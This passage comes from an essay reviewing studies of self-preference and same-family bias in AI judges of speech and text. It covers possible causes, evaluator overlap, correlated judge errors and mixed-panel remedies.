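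The older Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, gave Qwen3-Omni an average of 1.09 and every other system between 2.79 and 2.82, close to the worst rating. Luo and colleagues describe this as a marked bias toward Qwen3-Omni. I doubt that family explains it, because Qwen2.5-Omni is also in the Qwen family and scored as poorly as the unrelated systems. A gap this large could come from a technical property of Qwen3-Omni's recordings that has little to do with how supportive they sound.

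### Evidence from text judges

Neither StyleSet nor AEQ-Bench was designed to measure same-family preference. Several studies of written replies tested for it and found it more often than not, though the results differed greatly between judges.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) come closest to the corrected calculation in *PRIMEAPE*. They collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages, then checked whether judges favoured replies from their own or related models more than both the annotators and unrelated judges did. Judges did so in nine of twelve combinations of judge and related model, by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The largest preference was GPT-5's for replies by the much older GPT-4.

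Not every judge favoured its own family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own replies by 10.0 points but marked down GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 slightly disfavoured its own. The preference was larger for overall quality (5.7 points on average) and naturalness (5.3) than for safety (1.7). Empathy seems more like quality and naturalness, which are subjective, so this pattern raises concern about speech judges.

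Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether a precise rubric prevents self-preference. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains no commas. Among outputs that failed a criterion, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means no self-preference.

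On instruction-following, eleven of twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. On computer code, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. This overstates the problem, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly, and a ratio between two small error rates can be very large.

On medical conversations, which had more subjective criteria, the ratio was above 1 for six judges, below 1 for five and exactly 1 for one. It ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5. Criteria about communication were more vulnerable than those about accuracy. The reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five models, however, so a low ratio may partly reflect biases in the vote.

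Pombal and colleagues also found much more self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they rated one at a time. For speech, direct comparison made GPT-4o-audio considerably more accurate in AudioJudge, so the more accurate method may also allow more self-preference.

The most consistent result comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average. The table shows four of the eight models.

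| Judge | Positions by which it raised its own answer | Its own score minus outside judges' score (0 to 5) | Competitors it ranked below itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than outside judges did but ranked them much higher, probably because it scored every model strictly. Raw scores therefore need correcting for a judge's general leniency or strictness. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but outside judges already placed its answers around second. Its +0.97 is therefore nearly the largest shift possible, and its preference for its own answers may be stronger than the table can show.

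The judges showed this preference even when the models' names were hidden. In a separate test on 200 questions, revealing the names reduced the average preference slightly, by 0.09 positions. Blinded physician review was incomplete, so the study compares the judges only with one another. It shows that they disagree in their own favour, but not how far each is from doctors' judgements.

### Why a judge might favour its relatives

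If names don't explain the same-family effect, something in the output must. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable the wording of the replies was to each judge. Judges assigned about twice the probability to each word, or piece of a word, in a reply from a model in their own family as in one from an unrelated model. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated same-family effect by 61%, although this does not prove that predictability caused the effect.

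This explanation concerns words. If it also holds for speech judges, an assistant that writes its own replies would benefit more than a synthesiser that reads a fixed text. The words are equally predictable in the slow and brisk readings of the condolence, so a preference between them would have to come from something familiar in the voice.

An experiment could separate a judge's preference for its own family's delivery from its preference for that family's wording. Speech models from several families would read the same replies, and judges from each of those families and human listeners would rate every clip. Because the wording would be identical, any same-family preference would come from delivery. In a second round, each model would write its own replies, which would show how much the wording adds to that preference.

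### Test items by a judge's relative

A judge's family can influence a result even when the judge does not prefer its own family's output. In the counterfactual audit, Gemini models wrote and voiced both replies to each remark, and Gemini judges were the best at matching the replies to the speaker's tone. A preference for Gemini's style could not have helped them, because both replies had that style. But they may distinguish a reply to an angry person from a reply to a sad one in the same way as the model that wrote the replies, and that model's distinction determined the correct answer.

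The judges' ranking stayed broadly the same when Miller and colleagues had a GPT model write the items instead. However, they tried this only with the longer conversations, not with single remarks, where Gemini's lead was widest.

The overlap was greater in a study of translated conversation. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the checklist for each scenario and to judge translations against it. Gemini was also one of the ten translation systems being judged. They had reason to choose it as the judge, since it agreed with human annotators on 75.4% of items, compared with 69.2% for GPT-5.4. But an overall agreement rate can't show whether Gemini's errors as a judge favour its own translations.

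Even a judge that applied such a checklist perfectly could favor models from its own family. Suppose a model writes an empathy rubric that requires a reply to name the user's emotion and then offer help. A model from the same family that always answers this way would score well, but a system that says "Oh no" and pauses sympathetically would not. Developers can reduce this risk by having people write the criteria, or by checking whether a rubric written by a model from another family changes the ranking.

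### Judges that make the same mistakes

The SpeechJudgeAudit experiments used six judges, but two were versions of SpeechJudge and two were Gemini models. Related judges may have got a shared preference, such as the one for richer wording, from a common source. If so, agreement among all six is weaker evidence than agreement among six unrelated judges would be.

We can estimate how much weaker. If n judges are equally accurate and their errors correlate at r, averaging them is as good as averaging

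n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of such judges is worth more than 2.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE came from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic. They agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.46) more than with people (0.28). On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. Some of those disagreements may be due to annotator mistakes, since only one person labelled each pair.

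Among the twelve judges, pairs from the same family agreed hardly more than pairs from different families (0.30 against 0.29), except for two Llama models, which agreed at 0.64. Pombal and colleagues suggest that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on one another's outputs. The company that made a judge is therefore only a rough guide to which other judges will make the same mistakes.

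### Training a model on a relative's scores

Same-family preference would do more damage in a reward model than in a leaderboard. If the judge adds the same few points to every reply from a model in its family, the bonus makes no difference when training compares that model's replies with each other. But if the judge gives higher scores to replies that are more typical of the family, training would make the assistant's replies more typical without necessarily making them more comforting.

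A second judge from the same family might reward the same change, so the developer would need to check the result with listeners or an unrelated judge.

### What a mixed panel can correct

Averaging scores from judges of several families dilutes each judge's preference for its own family. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, that preference averaged 6.7 points. On a panel with one judge from each of four families, it would raise a system's average score by about 1.7 points if the system shared a family with one of the judges. If every competing system shares a family with one judge, most of the advantage cancels, but some remains because the preference ranges from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

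The composition of a panel of judges can change the results. Awuni and colleagues found that it altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that balanced the model families. Pombal and colleagues had five judges from different families vote on instruction-following criteria. Voting reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and accuracy did not fall.

A panel of judges can't remove an error that its members share. In PRIMEAPE, a majority vote of the five best judges did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and adding weaker judges lowered the score further.

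A stricter rule would exclude any judge related to either system in a comparison. For speech, this could leave few accurate judges. Excluding the Gemini judges whenever a Google voice competed would avoid one possible bias, but most of the other judges in the counterfactual audit did little better than guessing.
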